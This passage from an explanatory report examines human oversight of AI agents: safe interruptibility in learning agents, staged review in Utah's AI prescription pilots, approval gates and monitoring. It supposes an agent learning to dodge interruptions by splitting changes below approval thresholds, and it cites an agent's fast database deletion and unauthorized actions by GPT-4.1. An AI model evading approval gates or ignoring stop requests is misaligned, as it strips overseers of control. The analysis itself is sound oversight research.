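A Sarsa agent's later behavior depends on who supervised it and how often they stepped in. An observer could therefore see two copies of the same agent behave differently because one had a more cautious supervisor. Safe interruptibility removes this source of uncertainty in the long run.

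The result is hard to apply to agents built on language models. Developers who train these models with rewards commonly use policy-gradient methods, which learn from the actions the model takes, as Sarsa does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes these methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm can be easily fixed. Their proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite world in which the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Real agents can't do this, and repeating some actions, such as deleting a customer database, would be harmful.

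Constant interruption would also prevent the agent from exploring and learning, so θ must stay below 1 for a long time. One schedule in the proof sets it to 1 − 1/log(t) after t steps. Under that schedule, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop-button presses after a million steps. Another schedule rises faster in situations the agent often visits. A company is unlikely to accept either for a live database.

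Most language-model agents also don't change their parameters while they work. When a user interrupts, the message becomes part of the text the model is working from, so it can affect the rest of the session without any training. It can also affect later models if the developer trains on the transcript. If that training scores interrupted sessions as failures, a model could learn to avoid interruptions, for instance by splitting a large change into pieces too small to require approval. The 2016 theorem doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

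An agent should not ignore every interruption either. In about a third of interruptions to Claude Code, users supplied context or corrections, which they presumably wanted the agent to act on. Orseau and Armstrong instead assume that the designer has specified the task correctly, so an interruption contains nothing the agent should learn. Approval gates also differ because the agent knows they are coming. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent should prepare for a scheduled interruption, for example by finishing the current record, and that this "may require a completely different solution".

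### Loosening oversight by stages

A company can replace an approval gate with monitoring over time while keeping a fixed limit in place. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only topical treatments, a fixed limit that applies at every stage.

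An earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system must also pass uncertain cases to a physician, for example when the information conflicts, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for human review, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

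A clean first stage is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the error rate:

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 prescriptions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That upper limit falls to 0.6% after 500 prescriptions and to about 0.24% after Doctronic's 1,250. These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, as the paid testers did, the true rate after 100 clean approvals could be as high as 22%. A physician who is responsible for the patient is probably far more careful than the testers were, but a pilot could check by inserting a few deliberate errors.

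The last stage detects problems slowly. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong. A given week's sample has an 18% chance of containing an error, so the first one would take more than five weeks to turn up on average. (The 20 is invented.)

Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to shut down the Doctronic pilot (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). Doctronic replied that physicians oversee every prescription in the first phase and stay involved afterward, and state officials said they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such designs "becomes episodic rather than continuous". That description is fair, but continuous review is also weak if reviewers stop reading after the first 50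 cases. Staged review uses their attention early, when they know least about the system.

Loosening review in stages also affects what clinics and patients can predict. A patient's wait depends on when a physician is free only in the first stage. Because the thresholds are patient counts, a clinic can estimate when each change will come. A rule that loosened review only after good results would be safer but harder to plan around. Patients who don't know whether they are the 90th or the 150th can't tell whether a physician will see the prescription before they do.

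The early record helps predict later behavior only if the system stays the same. If a company updates the model at patient 400, the first 399 cases came from a different system, and returning to an earlier stage would be sensible.

### The case for frequent approval

Frequent approval is easiest to defend when an action is irreversible. A person monitoring the Cursor agent could not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds, and reviewing it afterward would not have brought the data back. Only a control that acts before the deletion, such as an approval gate, can help. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, an approval gate kept GPT-4.1 from taking unauthorized actions.

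This defense supports gates on irreversible actions more than gates on everything. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A supervisor who has to approve only those, about one action in a hundred, is more likely to read each request. But it can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Even correcting a postal code can't be fully undone if the database doesn't keep the old value or automatically mails a confirmation to the new address. A company that can't reliably identify its agents' irreversible actions has more reason to gate every action.

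Frequent approval also makes it clear who is responsible. If a supervisor must sign off on every write, the company knows whom to ask when a customer complains, and the supervisor has a reason to check each request. But nobody can review 600 requests in a row carefully, so the signature may only assign blame to someone who had little chance of preventing the error. If the supervisor instead approves a plan and the company keeps a complete log, the company can still identify who is responsible, and that person only has to make a judgment they are able to make.

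A further argument for human approval is that people don't yet understand agents well enough to know what to limit. A fixed limit stops only what its designer thought of, and a classifier may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. A person might notice that a request is odd even if no rule forbids it. The low detection rates also come from reviews of an agent whose requests are nearly always fine. Someone reviewing a less trustworthy agent would find more to refuse and might stay alert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

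This is a strong argument for requiring frequent approvals while an agent is new, and it also supports loosening that requirement in stages as the agent's record grows. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its own experiment supports this for routine coding. There is much less evidence for medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

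### When a restriction should make behavior more predictable

The table lists the conditions that seem to matter most. "AI agents" means the main evidence comes from software agents, often with simulated users. "Analogy" means it comes from vehicles, aircraft, robots or mathematics.

| Condition | Effect on predictability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software enforces the limit, and nobody has to act during the task | Raises it | AI agents (incidents), analogy (aircraft) |
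| The agent has the information it needs before it starts | Raises it | AI agents (experiments) |
| Requests are few and concern plans or irreversible actions | Raises it | AI agents (usage records and one experiment) |
| A time limit and a safe default apply if nobody answers | Raises it | Analogy (aircraft that lose their radio link) |
| Control stays with one party for a minimum time, except in emergencies | Raises it | Analogy (control theory) |
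| The reviewer sees dozens of routine requests in a row | Lowers it, compared with an attentive reviewer | AI agents (experiment) |
| The agent's confidence doesn't separate its errors from its successes | Lowers it, if people rely on the agent to ask | AI agents (tests of confidence) |
| Many agents depend on the same few people | Lowers it | Analogy (the Waymo backlog) |
| The rules change with a mode that the user can't see | Lowers it | Analogy (cockpits) |
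| The agent learns from being interrupted | Lowers it | Analogy (proofs about simple learners) |

These conditions favor a combination of controls for the postal codes. The agent works on a copy of the database through an account that can change only the address fields. When it finishes, the supervisor gets a summary of the changes, grouped by type, and a random sample of 30 records to check by hand. If 5% of the addresses are wrong, the sample has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. The supervisor then accepts or rejects the whole batch. If they haven't answered by five o'clock, the old addresses stay in place.

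The supervisor makes one decision instead of 600, and the company can keep the old copy in case the decision is wrong. The colleague with the mailing still can't be sure the new addresses will be ready, but will find out by five.
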